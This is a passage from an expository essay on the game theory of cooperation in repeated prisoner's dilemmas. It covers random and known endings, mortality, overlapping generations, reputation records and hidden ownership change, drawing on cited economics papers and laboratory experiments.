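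Suppose each player had a chance s of surviving each round before learning the date, independently of the other. Both cooperate until their own last round, defect in that round, and respond to any earlier defection by defecting. Consider a player with two rounds left. Defecting now gains 2 points if the partner cooperates, which has probability s, and 1 point if this happens to be the partner's last round. The expected gain is 2s + (1−s), or 1 + s. But defecting also loses 4 points next round if the partner would otherwise have cooperated then, which has probability s². The player cooperates if

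4s² ≥ 1 + s,

or s is at least about 0.64. The same condition covers all earlier rounds.

A player close to death has a reason to hide it, because the partner probably expects to live longer and will cooperate next round if nothing seems wrong. In the ordinary random-end game, where neither player knows either date, grim trigger needs s² ≥ 1/2, or an s of at least about 0.71. Cooperation is therefore slightly easier here when each player privately knows their own date. The two thresholds are equal in Salmi's main example, but Salmi notes that the private-knowledge threshold is lower when defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, as it does with our payoffs. If both dates were announced, the end would be known and backward induction would apply again.

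Salmi also considers players whose last rounds are the same with probability α and otherwise independent. If cooperating loses a player 1 point and gives the other player 3, the simple strategy above can't be an equilibrium when α is 1/2 or more, however long the game, because a player near the end thinks it too likely that the partner is also near the end. But for almost every α below 1, Salmi constructs another equilibrium in which the players cooperate for a long time and then begin to defect at random as their own deadlines approach. The average payoff approaches that of full cooperation as the chance of ending in any round approaches zero. Salmi suggests that an organisation planning changes might do better to tell its employees privately than to announce the changes publicly.

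The players' information can come much closer to common knowledge than this. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, shows that they can cooperate even if three things are true of the number of rounds, T:

- They always know T to within a fixed number of rounds.
- With probability 1 − ε they know T exactly, and know that they know it, through about εT layers of "I know that you know".
- The actual T differs from its average by an exponentially small amount.

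For a game of 1,000 rounds and ε = 0.01, the second condition allows ten layers. Common knowledge would need infinitely many layers, and backward induction over a long game uses a great many. In *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, an earlier version of the work, the players know the length to within a single round, but the equilibria are Nash equilibria that need not be subgame perfect.

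*Time to Defect* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, 2007) uses a simpler arrangement. Each player privately receives a number, and the larger of the two is the length of the game. The players know how far apart the numbers are but not whose is larger. If the gap is five, a player with the number 20 knows that the game will last 20 or 25 rounds. A partner with 25 would think it might last 30, and a player with 30 would think it might last 35. Both players know that the game is finite, but they share no round from which to reason backward. Cooperating until the round that looks like the last is then an equilibrium, and so is defecting throughout.

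### Mortals and immortals

A random end can therefore preserve cooperation that a known end would destroy, if it gives the players no shared limit and the chance of continuing, δ, stays high enough. In the basic model, however, a random end makes cooperation harder to sustain than no end does. For players with patience β who would die together, steady cooperation requires βδ ≥ 1/2, so the largest chance of death that they can tolerate in each round is 1 − 1/(2β). That is 44 per cent at β = 0.9, 17 per cent at β = 0.6 and zero at β = 0.5. If β is lower still, steady cooperation is impossible even for immortals. In some richer models, where death does more than shorten the future, a random end can support more cooperation than no end.

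Perfectly patient immortals have an infinite total payoff whether they cooperate or defect, so their strategies are usually compared by long-run average payoff per round. Steady cooperation averages 3 points. A player who defects against grim trigger gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, which averages 1 because a single round doesn't affect an endless average. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even without death or impatience. Kreps and colleagues note that subgame-perfect equilibria of the endless game can produce any feasible average that gives both players at least the payoff from mutual defection.

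As the chance of death approaches zero, the mortal game becomes more like the immortal one. Lengthening a game with a known end does not have this effect. A game with δ = 0.999 lasts 1,000 rounds on average and readily supports cooperation, but players who reason by backward induction will not cooperate in a game of exactly 1,000 rounds, or even a million.

Cooperation depends on the chance of death between meetings, not on the length of life in years. Two perfectly patient business partners with a 50 per cent chance of parting each year would be exactly at the threshold for cooperation if they met annually. If they met monthly, the chance of another meeting would be about 94 per cent. Benoît and Krishna likewise observe that real agents don't live extremely long, but may act many times in a short life.

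Immortals who rarely meet can have the opposite problem. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Game Theory of the Immortals* reasoned that two immortals in a finite group would meet infinitely often and so ought to cooperate. Another replied that if they discount the future strongly, even infinitely many meetings have a finite value, which may be less than the gain from defecting now. If a player values each day at 99 per cent of the day before and meets the same partner every hundred days, the next meeting is worth only 0.37 times as much as the current one, which is too little for steady cooperation.

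### Would immortals put off cooperating?

One might still object that immortals have no urgency. If there is always another round, why start cooperating in this one?

The objection has some force for perfectly patient immortals. Two players could defect for a million rounds, cooperate ever after, and still average 3 points a round. They would average the same if they cooperated from the start, so they have no reason in the model to prefer delay. With δ = 0.9, players who defected for the first ten rounds would each lose about 13 of the 30 points they could expect from steady cooperation. Even so, delay can still happen in equilibrium, because defecting is the best reply to a partner who is also waiting until round eleven to cooperate.

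An immortal player with β = 0.9 loses the same 13 points by delaying, so impatience alone can give players a reason to start soon. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a higher death rate can make players want to start cooperating sooner, but it also reduces the value of cooperation and so weakens their reason to cooperate at all.

To make the objection work, we would have to add a benefit that the players can collect at once, and a reason for each to wait for the other. Suppose either player can pay 1 point to complete a task that gives both of them 3 points immediately, after which the game is over. If both pay in the same round, each bears the full cost. Each would like the other to pay. In the equilibrium where both choose at random with the same probability p in every round, paying now must be worth as much as waiting:

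2 = 3p + (1−p) · 2δ.

Solving this gives p = 2(1−δ)/(3−2δ). In any round, each player pays with probability 1/6 if the chance of death is 10 per cent, and with probability 1/2 if it is 50 per cent. As the chance of death approaches zero, so does p. The risk of death gives players a reason to pay sooner, because a player who waits may lose the 3 points.

But each player's expected score is 2 points at every death rate, so the extra haste leaves them no better off. Impatience would again have the same effect on p. The game also has equilibria in which one player always acts immediately, and these exist even without a risk of death. Someone who argues that mortality promotes cooperation by creating urgency would therefore have to show that the situation resembles this task more than a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that the players aren't already impatient enough to act.

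### What each ending allows

The table assumes that players reason perfectly and see each other's past moves. "Possible" means that cooperation is an equilibrium, though permanent defection usually is too. The thresholds apply to steady cooperation with our payoffs.

| How the game ends | Is cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma? | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Known last round | No | Length and rationality are common knowledge, and nothing after the last round depends on conduct |
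| Known last round, with doubt about the other player | Yes, until near the end | The right kind of doubt and a long enough game |
| Random end, constant chance of continuing | Yes, if βδ ≥ 1/2 | No shared limit on length |
| Random end with a shared limit | No | Players act on even the smallest gains |
| Chance of continuing falls towards zero | No | Players foresee the fall; some cooperation can survive if they can choose how much to cooperate and the fall is slow enough |
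| Each player knows only their own last round | Yes, until that round, if s is at least about 0.64 | Independent deaths and perfect patience; closely linked deaths require a more complicated strategy |
| Length almost, but not quite, common knowledge | Yes, in long games | The exact form of the remaining doubt |
| No end, impatient players | Yes, if β ≥ 1/2 | How often the players meet |
| No end, perfectly patient players | Yes | Players compare long-run averages |

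## What changes when one player dies and the others play on?

In most of the games discussed so far, one death ends play for everyone. But when a shopkeeper dies, the customers go to another shop, and a firm that loses an employee usually hires a replacement. The survivors still have a future, and whether they cooperate depends on how much of that future a player would lose by defecting.

Suppose the players are perfectly patient and each survives a round with probability s, independently of the others. The value of s at which steady cooperation becomes possible depends a good deal on what happens after a death.

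| Arrangement | Lowest s for steady cooperation | Expected life at that s |
|---|---|---|
| A pair stops when either player dies | 0.71 | 3.4 rounds |
| A group of ten stops when anyone dies | 0.93 | 15 rounds |
| Survivors get new partners who can see their records | 0.5 | 2 rounds |
| Survivors get new partners who know nothing about them, but nobody can leave a living partner | 0.71 | 3.4 rounds |
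| Anyone can leave at any time and at once find a partner who knows nothing about them | none | – |

A pair needs s² ≥ 1/2, as before, even if the survivor then lives alone on an income that doesn't depend on past conduct.

Suppose each member of a group of n gets 3 points if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 5. The game continues only if all n members survive the round, so cooperation can last only if sⁿ ≥ 1/2, where s is each member's chance of surviving a round. Each member's expected lifespan must then be at least roughly one and a half rounds per group member, or about 145 rounds in a group of 100.

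A group might instead carry on without replacing its dead until only one member is left. The last two members are an ordinary pair, so they need an s of at least 0.71 to cooperate. If s is lower, they defect. Three members then know that cooperation would stop at the next death, so they would need s³ ≥ 1/2, which is a stricter condition, and they defect too. The same reasoning applies to every larger group. This is backward induction over the number of survivors instead of the number of rounds. If s is above 0.71, groups of every size can cooperate.

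Cooperation is easier when new partners can see a player's record, because a partner's death no longer ends the punishment for defecting. A defector gets 5 points once and then 1 point a round from every later partner, so only the player's own survival matters and the condition for cooperation is s ≥ 1/2. If new partners can't see records, the threshold goes back to 0.71, because defectors and cooperators get the same fresh start when a partner dies. Replacing dead partners then gives survivors more rounds to play but no more reason to cooperate.

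### Leaving a partner at will

The last arrangement in the table is the worst for cooperation. If everyone cooperates with a new partner straight away, a player can defect, leave, and do the same to someone else in the next round. With s = 0.99, this earns 500 points over an average life, compared with 300 for cooperating. A longer life doesn't discourage defection here, because it gives the defector more partners to exploit.

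In *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008) studied a game in which players die at random, newcomers replace them, and either partner can end the relationship after any round. They proved that no equilibrium of this game has everybody cooperating from the first round of a partnership. Their remedy lowers the payoff at the start of a partnership by having both partners defect for the first k rounds and cooperate afterwards. Each leaves if the other deviates.

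A player who defects later on gains 2 points, but then has to go through k opening rounds with someone new, at 1 point each instead of 3. Those losses count only for as long as both of the original partners would have lived, because a death would have sent the survivor back to the beginning anyway. The condition is therefore

s² + s⁴ + … + s²ᵏ ≥ 1.

(With other payoffs, the 1 on the right becomes (T−R)/(R−P).) One opening round is never enough, since s² is less than 1 for any mortal player. Two are enough if s is at least 0.79, and three are enough if s is at least 0.74. If s is below 0.71, no number of opening rounds is enough.

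This way of keeping people honest lowers the average score from 3 points a round to about 2.3 when s = 0.9 and there are two opening rounds, because players have to start again whenever a partner dies.

A mixed population can do a little better than one in which everyone opens with two rounds of defection. By Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's formulas, if s = 0.98 and about 94 per cent of players open with one round of defection while the rest open with two, both kinds average 2.91 points a round, compared with 2.84 if everyone opened with two. When players of different kinds meet, the one with the longer opening exploits the other in the second round and they part. The risk of such a match gives players a reason to stay in a good one, so most of them can open with just one round of defection.

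These openings can evolve without anyone designing them. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) used the same payoffs as ours in a population where strategies spread if they earn more than average. Their players discount the future instead of dying, and a pair whose moves differ goes back to the start of its sequence. In this model, stable cooperation has to begin with a "hazing period" of at least two rounds of mutual defection.

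How common each strategy is at the start also matters. Suppose players value the next round at 0.9 times the current one and choose sequences of five moves, repeating the last move forever. Permanent defection then becomes less common relative to defecting four times and cooperating thereafter, unless permanent defection is more than about four times as common. But Russell and colleagues found that populations reach strategies with longer hazing periods (the defections before cooperation begins) from a wider range of starting points, so a population may settle on a longer hazing period than cooperation requires.

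### Punishment by the whole community

If players can't choose their partners, a community may be able to deter defection even when each player knows only what has happened to them personally. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, gave an example in which anyone who suffers a defection starts defecting against everybody. Their partners do the same, and eventually the defections reach the player who defected first.

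This punishes many innocent players, but Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found it more robust than economists had thought. It works among players who can't recognise one another, doesn't require extreme patience, and still works with small amounts of noise.

Mortality weakens the punishment, though, because the offender may die before it comes back to them. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so in a community of 1,000 a single defection needs at least ten rounds to reach everyone. With s = 0.9, the offender has only a 35 per cent chance of living that long. Newcomers who have never met a defector would slow the spread further. In an infinitely large population the punishment never returns to the offender, which is why Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara couldn't rely on it in their model.

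### What a record has to contain

Larger communities need some way for information to travel with the players, and even a crude one may help. In *Voluntarily separable repeated Prisonerʼs Dilemma with reference letters*, Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2012) let partners give each other letters confirming at least that they had started cooperating. Partners would write these letters voluntarily, even at some disadvantage to themselves. Kandori proved a full folk theorem for communities whose members carry a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with their conduct.

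Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, asked what a player's record must contain when players are mortal. Their model has an infinite population in which each player faces a constant chance of death, and newcomers with blank records replace the dead. Each round, everyone meets a new partner and sees only that partner's record.

With our payoffs, a record that lists a player's own past moves fails however long the players live, though it seems the natural choice. Suppose another defection on the record would reduce a player's future payoff by K points. The record doesn't show whom the player defected against, so K is the same for every partner, while the immediate gain from defecting is 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

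If K is more than 2, the player cooperates with everybody, including known defectors. If K is less than 1, the player defects against everybody. A K between 1 and 2 would make the player defect on cooperators and cooperate with defectors, but then two players with the same record could not both be making their best move when they met. So each player treats all partners alike, and nobody has a reason to keep a clean record.

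Clark and colleagues conclude that permanent defection is the only strict equilibrium here, meaning the only one in which every player always has a single best move. The restriction to strict equilibria matters because, as they note, Takahashi in 2010 constructed efficient equilibria from players' own past moves under more permissive conditions.

Adding the partners' moves to the record removes the difficulty. Everyone starts in good standing. Two players in good standing cooperate, and if either is in bad standing, both defect. A player keeps good standing as long as each round ends in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so a player loses it by defecting against a cooperator but not by defecting against a partner in bad standing. As lives get longer and recording errors rarer, the share of players who cooperate can approach 100 per cent. Online marketplaces also differ in whether they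 show how a user's partners behaved. According to Clark and colleagues, eBay users learn nothing about how a partner's earlier partners behaved, whereas Airbnb users can look up the feedback that a partner left about other people.

Errors make it unwise to punish players for life. Suppose a player who loses good standing never regains it, and each round carries a 1 per cent chance that a mistake spoils a good record. With s = 0.99, only half the population would be in good standing, and only a quarter of meetings would be cooperative. With s = 0.9, about 92 per cent would be in good standing, because newcomers with clean records arrive faster. One of Clark and colleagues' constructions lets offenders return to good standing after a set number of rounds of mutual defection. In a model by the economist Harry Pei, where players can erase parts of their own records, very long lives destroy almost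 all cooperation.

Records of a player's own moves can be enough to support cooperation if players lose more by cooperating with a defector than they gain by defecting on a cooperator. When that gain is large, the loss must exceed it by a wide margin. With such records, some players may have to cooperate even with known defectors, because otherwise too many people would end up with records so bad that they never cooperate again.

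Letting players refuse to play also helps. If a refusal leaves both players with less than mutual cooperation would have brought, nobody gains by refusing a cooperator. The record therefore doesn't have to penalise refusals, and players can shun offenders without damaging their own standing. The freedom to leave ruins cooperation among strangers, but it supports cooperation when a player's next partner can see why the last partnership ended.

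### Known deaths at different times

All these players are unsure when they will die. If their lives overlap, they may not need to be.

Imagine an organisation with two members, each of whom lives for exactly four rounds. Every second round the older member dies and a newcomer takes the empty place. Everyone knows everyone's date of death, and they follow this plan:

| Your age | Partner's age | Your move | Partner's move | Your points |
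|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 |

If anyone departs from the plan, all the members defect from then on, including those who join later.

Nobody can punish a member after the last round of life, so the plan lets that member defect in that round. At age three, cooperating brings 3 points now and 5 in the last round, while defecting brings 5 and then 1. At age two, accepting a round of exploitation brings 8 points over the rest of life, compared with 3 for refusing. A newcomer expects 11 points from following the plan and 8 from defecting immediately. If two players were born together and died together after four rounds, they would defect throughout and get 4 points each.

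Cooperation can survive when members know when they will die, but only if the organisation has no known end. If everyone knew who the last newcomer would be, that person would have no successor to tolerate them in old age, and so no reason to tolerate an elder. The elder would then have nothing to gain by cooperating at age three, and by the same reasoning cooperation would fail in every earlier generation.

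Economists call this an overlapping-generations game. Cremer's *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) uses the idea to explain how a long-lived organisation changes the incentives of members who won't be there long. One of its conclusions is that giving the youngest workers the hardest tasks can be best, which is similar to our members being exploited for a round at age two.

Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved more generally that players can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and periods of overlap are long enough. Unlike Benoit and Krishna's theorem for games with a known end, this result doesn't require the single-round game to have several equilibria. It also doesn't require payoffs to vary in the way Fudenberg and Maskin required for three or more players, because the punishers can collect their reward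 once the offender is dead and can't share in it.

Kandori assumed that players don't discount the future. Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, proved related results for players who do, provided they are patient enough. Kim and Morooka (2024), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, worked out in detail how impatience changes the average payoffs players can reach in these games. Suppose points in the second half of life are worth half as much as points in the first half. If the young always defected and the old always cooperated, each player would collect 5 points a round in the first half and nothing in the second. Weighted by how much the player cares about each half, that averages 3.3 points a round, which is more than steady cooperation brings, though the old would still need a reason to cooperate.

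### What the newcomers know

Our four-round plan assumes that newcomers know the organisation's whole history. Suppose they see only the round just before they arrived, in which both members defected. The younger member may have been punishing the elder for an earlier offence, or may have just wanted the extra point, and the newcomer can't tell which. If the newcomer punishes the younger member in both cases, nobody will be willing to punish a dishonest elder, but if the newcomer forgives in both cases, nobody will be willing to support an honest one.

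Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, studied a model in which the young can give part of what they have to the old. If players don't randomize their choices, even mild limits on what they know about the past rule out such gifts. If they choose at random between giving and not giving, gifts become possible again, and a version of the folk theorem holds with very little information. But these equilibria require each player to be exactly indifferent between the two choices. When Bhaskar let preferences vary slightly at random, only the outcome with no gifts remained an equilibrium. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, likewise found that cooperation fails in certain classes of games if newcomers see only the recent past.

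It also matters whether players care about their successors. Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2006), in *A "Super" Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games*, start from dynasties in which each player values a successor's points as an immortal player would value their own later points. If every generation can see the full history, the equilibria are exactly those of the ordinary repeated game, in which nobody dies.

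In the next model, each player lives for one round and learns about the past only through a private message from their predecessor. All the old equilibria remain, but new ones appear. With three or more dynasties that care enough about their successors, a prisoner's dilemma can have equilibria in which everyone gets less than their minimax payoff, which an immortal player would never accept. In these equilibria, players sometimes can't pass on something their successors need to know, and members of the same generation have different beliefs about what has happened.

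Experiments with overlapping lives have so far been discouraging. In *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), subjects did not take advantage of the overlap between generations. In *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*, Xu and Potters (2018) compared two-member organisations that replaced one member at a time with others that replaced both at once. Newcomers to the overlapping organisations responded to what had happened before they arrived, as the theory predicts, but the experiment gave at best weak support to the idea that overlap encourages cooperation.

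### Mortal players who learn

So far each player has known the others' strategies in equilibrium. Vanessa Kosoy's "mortal population game" drops that assumption and lets players learn from experience. The population is again infinite, everyone has the same chance of dying each round, and newcomers replace the dead. Players meet at random regardless of age and know only what has happened in their own games.

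The mix of ages soon stops changing, with a share (1−s)sᵏ of the population having played exactly k rounds. Under fairly general assumptions, the population as a whole also has at least one steady state, in which each player faces the same mix of moves every round and cannot affect how later partners behave. Most sensible learners will eventually find the best reply to an unchanging mix, even one that expects the next game to resemble a random past game. If lives are long, players spend most of their time playing that best reply, so the steady states approach Nash equilibria of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection.

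Kosoy leaves open whether populations always settle into a steady state. Populations of suitable learners do so in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as rock-paper-scissors. The question matters less in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to any mix of moves.

Clark and colleagues' model has the same random deaths, replacement and random meetings, yet nearly everyone can cooperate in it because players carry records and know how others will respond to them. Since both models include random death, it can't explain why only one allows cooperation.

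Short lives could still make Kosoy's population look cooperative. Suppose newcomers cooperate for ten rounds before they learn that defecting is better for them. With s = 0.9, about 65 per cent of the population would be cooperating at any time, compared with 1 per cent if s = 0.999. Raising the death rate would increase cooperation, but only because most players would die before they learned to defect.

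## Can shorter lives ever support more cooperation than longer ones?

Shorter lives can support more cooperation than longer ones in models where a long life changes what others know about a player. Over a long life, a player may build up a good record that takes no further effort to keep, or partners may become so sure of the player's character that one more good deed makes no difference. In the basic repeated game, which lacks these features, a higher death rate only weakens the reason to cooperate.

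### Records that players can edit

In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) models players from two large populations who are paired at random, one from each, to play a single round. Each move produces a signal, which the player can keep on their record or erase. Pei had in mind restaurants that bribe customers to withdraw bad reviews. Partners see the remaining signals, but not the player's age or how many were erased. Each player survives the round with probability s, and newcomers with empty records replace those who die.

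Pei proved that, for any fixed patience β below 1, players with long enough lives almost always defect in every equilibrium as s approaches 1.

A player who defects and erases the evidence keeps the same record and prospects, so the threat of losing a good record can't deter defection. Only the promise of a better record can induce cooperation, and a player's prospects can't keep improving forever.

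With our payoffs, we can count how often such promises can work. Cooperating costs at least 1 point now, so it must raise the value of the player's future by at least 1/(βs) points. That future is worth at most 5/(1−βs), if every partner lets the player exploit them, and at least 1/(1−βs), since the player can always defect. The expected number of times a player cooperates in a lifetime is therefore at most

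4βs/(1−βs).

With β = 0.95, this is less than 76 however long the player lives. At most about 7 per cent of moves can be cooperative if players live for 1,000 rounds on average, and less than 1 per cent if they live for 10,000.

The result depends on players being impatient. If they are perfectly patient, the limit is 4s/(1−s), which grows with the length of life, and Pei notes that the proof no longer works. Raising s therefore has a different effect here from raising β.

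### Juniors and seniors

Players with very short lives don't cooperate either. For lifespans in between, Pei constructed an equilibrium with two groups. Players who have never cooperated are juniors, and cooperating once makes a player a senior for life. Seniors always defect, while juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other. A junior accepts the loss from cooperating once because it can then exploit later juniors as a senior.

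Pei's formulas give these results for our payoffs and β = 0.95:

| Survival probability, s | Average life | Share of moves that are cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 rounds | equilibrium doesn't exist |
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 37% |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 10% |
| 0.98 | 50 rounds | 2% |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | equilibrium doesn't exist |

At s = 0.99 there are too few juniors to make seniority worth what players give up for it, though players who live that long might cooperate in some other equilibrium. When the average life is 1,000 rounds, the 7 per cent limit applies to every equilibrium, so players who live for two rounds can do better than that population ever could.

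Even so, nobody in this equilibrium cooperates more than once in a lifetime, and most of the cooperation consists of juniors giving way to seniors. The equilibrium also depends on the payoffs. With our payoffs, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point against a defector and 2 against a cooperator, so a junior who is indifferent about cooperating with another junior prefers to cooperate with a senior. If S were −1 instead of 0, the player would give up 2 points in both cases. Pei showed that in that situation, if records depend only on a player's own moves, no cooperative equilibrium survives small, private variations in the players' payoffs, whatever their lifespan.

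In a 2025 version of the paper, players may be able to add signals instead of removing them. Very long-lived players still almost never cooperate, but whether players with intermediate lifespans can cooperate depends on whether they can add signals or remove them.

### Losing a record without dying

In Pei's model, death cuts short a player's future and removes an old record. Only the removal of records helps cooperation. Pei points out that the model is equivalent to one in which nobody dies, but each player loses their record with probability 1−s after every round. A player's actions before the loss don't affect what happens after it, so the rounds after the loss give the player no more reason to cooperate now than rounds after death would.

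The players would make the same moves in both versions, but they would be much better off if they lost only their records. With β = 0.95 and s = 0.5, a newcomer's future is worth about 3.8 points if half the players die each round and about 40 if half lose their records instead. A life of constant mutual defection that lasts 100 rounds on average is worth about 17 points, so a player who could choose would prefer it to a short life with more cooperation.

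Pei suggests that review platforms could delete old reviews, for instance by showing only the average rating from the last six months. A restaurant could then no longer rely on old praise while erasing every new complaint. Showing only the last ten reviews wouldn't help, because a restaurant that erased all its new reviews would keep the old ten on display.

For a similar reason, the result requires that partners can't see gaps in a record. If they knew how many games a player had played, or when each signal arrived, they could hold missing signals against the player. Long lives do support cooperation in Clark and colleagues' model, where players can't edit their records, which include their partners' moves.

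### When a reputation fades

A record may stop encouraging good conduct once its readers have made up their minds, even if nobody can edit it. Economists usually study this with a model of a firm that serves a new customer each round. Effort costs the firm money and makes a good outcome more likely, but customers see only the outcomes. A few firms are committed, meaning they always make an effort. An ordinary firm cares only about profit, but it can gain for a while by imitating a committed one.

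*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that the imitation can't last if an ordinary firm would not make the same effort in a game with only one round. No matter how patient the firm is, its customers eventually become certain that it is ordinary.

To see why, suppose customers kept believing that the firm might be committed. After enough outcomes, they could believe this only if ordinary and committed firms behaved alike. But then one bad outcome would barely change their beliefs, so an ordinary firm could skip the effort with almost no harm to its reputation. Many small lapses would eventually show customers that it was ordinary. If customers could see effort directly, a single lapse could reveal an ordinary firm, and fear of exposure could keep it working forever.

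Cripps and colleagues concluded that in a model of lasting reputations, uncertainty about a player's type must be "continually replenished". Death can replenish it if new players take over the names of the dead.

### A firm that may have changed hands

In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) describe a simplified version of a model they published in 2001. A firm is either competent, and can choose to make an effort, or inept, and never makes one. After each sale the owner stays with probability s. Otherwise a new owner, who may be inept, takes over without the customers noticing. A competent firm makes an effort to show that it isn't inept, hence the title of a companion paper, *Your Reputation is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like to Be* (1998).

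Suppose a good outcome has an 80 per cent chance with effort and a 20 per cent chance without it, and half of new owners are competent. Customers value a good outcome at 1 and pay its expected value. If competent firms always make an effort, a customer who thought the firm competent with probability μ will, after a good outcome, revise this to

s · 0.8μ/[0.8μ + 0.2(1−μ)] + (1−s) · ½.

The first part is Bayes' rule, weighted by the chance that the owner has stayed, and the second part allows for a new owner. After a bad outcome, 0.8 and 0.2 swap places.

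With s = 0.95 and μ starting at 0.5, one good outcome raises μ to 0.785. More good outcomes raise it toward 0.967 but never above, because there is always a chance that the owner has just changed. A bad outcome then lowers μ to 0.861 and the price from 0.78 to 0.72.

Without replacement, μ could climb to 0.9999. A bad outcome would then lower μ only to 0.9996 and reduce the price by only about 0.0002, so the firm would have almost no reason to make an effort. Customers who foresaw this would not reward the firm for reaching such a high reputation, so it would also lose its incentive to make an effort at slightly lower reputations, and so on down to low ones. Mailath and Samuelson show that with numbers like these and no replacement, there is only one equilibrium in which the firm doesn't randomize and its conduct depends only on what customers currently believe about it. In that equilibrium,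 the firm never makes an effort.

The next table shows how the chance of replacement affects a firm's incentive when β = 0.95. The last column gives the highest cost of effort that the next sale's price alone would repay, whatever the firm's current reputation.

| Chance of hidden replacement after each sale | Highest μ | μ after one bad outcome | Highest cost repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.008 |
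| 5% | 0.967 | 0.861 | 0.035 |
| 20% | 0.872 | 0.603 | 0.073 |
| 50% | 0.702 | 0.435 | 0.046 |
| 80% | 0.568 | 0.449 | 0.008 |

Owners who last five sales on average will bear about nine times as much cost as owners who last 100. When replacement is rare, customers become so sure of the firm that a good outcome barely raises the price. When it is very common, the owner probably won't be there to collect the higher price. The true cost limits are higher than these because a good outcome also raises later prices, but they too shrink towards zero at both extremes.

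This benefit comes from hidden replacement, and random death alone would not produce it. If customers noticed each change of owner, they would judge every new owner afresh and could again become almost certain about them. Each owner would then face the same game as without replacement, but with a shorter future. Replacement also wouldn't help if every new owner were competent, since customers would have nothing to worry about. Customers can wonder whether a firm has changed even if its owner stays. Mailath and Samuelson say their "replacement" could be the loss of a key employee or a disruption in supplies.

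Customers who could coordinate wouldn't need the uncertainty to motivate the firm. They could respond to a bad outcome by paying low prices for several rounds, which would make effort worthwhile even for an immortal firm that everyone knew to be competent, if the firm's cost of effort was low enough. Mailath and Samuelson exclude such punishments because they have in mind many customers who each see only their own outcome.

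### How much replacement is enough?

Hidden replacement can also preserve the older kind of reputation, in which an ordinary firm imitates a committed one. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) calculated how much an ordinary firm is sure to earn if new owners are sometimes committed. A patient firm can always rebuild its reputation, because customers must allow for the chance that a committed owner has just taken over, however badly the firm has behaved. If 5 per cent of owners change each round and half of the new ones are committed, the chance that the owner is committed never falls below 2.5 per cent.

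If replacement is rare and the firm is patient enough, it is guaranteed to earn, after any history, almost as much as if it could publicly commit to making an effort. But for a given level of patience, the guarantee weakens if replacement is too rare. By the formula in Mailath and Samuelson's survey, if half of new owners are committed, a firm with β = 0.999 has the strongest guarantee when its owner has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being replaced each round.

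Wiseman (2008), however, found in *Reputation and impermanent types* that a firm can't sustain any reputation for toughness if its type changes too often. The firm in the model faces possible competitors in one market after another, and its type switches at random between tough, which always fights them, and weak, which would rather let them in. Frequent switches make its past conduct too poor a guide to what it will do next.

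### Forgetting instead of replacing

Customers can also remain uncertain because they see only part of a firm's history. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model in which each customer sees only how the firm treated the previous one. If at least half of firms are committed, an ordinary firm's reputation can last even if no one dies and no firm changes hands, but the firm will often behave badly. It makes an effort for one customer, takes advantage of the resulting trust by making none for the next, and then has to win customers back.

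Coarse ratings can do better. In another model in the survey, an agency collects all the noisy outcomes but publishes only its latest rating, from a small number of grades. After a low rating, customers punish the firm for a while. The firm makes an effort at all other times, and punishments are rare. Customers never learn enough to tell whether the firm is committed or ordinary, so its reputation survives without a change of owner.

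## Do people cooperate more when the end is random?

In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more when the end is random than when they know the last round, but the difference is usually small until they have played several games. Most of the evidence comes from students playing prisoner's dilemmas for money. In the games with a random end, a die roll or a computer draw after each round determines whether the same pair plays again.

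Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. In the first round, 19 per cent of their subjects cooperated when the chance of another round, δ, was about 0.1, 30 per cent when it was 0.5, and 36 per cent when it was about 0.9. Their larger study, *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (1983), used twelve sets of payoffs and found no steady rise. As δ increased, cooperation went from 18 per cent to 37 per cent and then down to 29 per cent. Roth later called the evidence equivocal.

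Both experiments had flaws that make their results hard to interpret. The subjects played against the experimenter, who followed tit for tat or grim trigger, and their pay wasn't proportional to their points. Each subject also played only one game under each condition, which turned out to matter a lot.

### Random and known ends of the same length

Raising δ also makes games longer, and people might cooperate more in longer games even if they knew which round was last. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) separated the effect of length from the effect of a random end by comparing games that ended at random with games that had a known last round and the same expected length.

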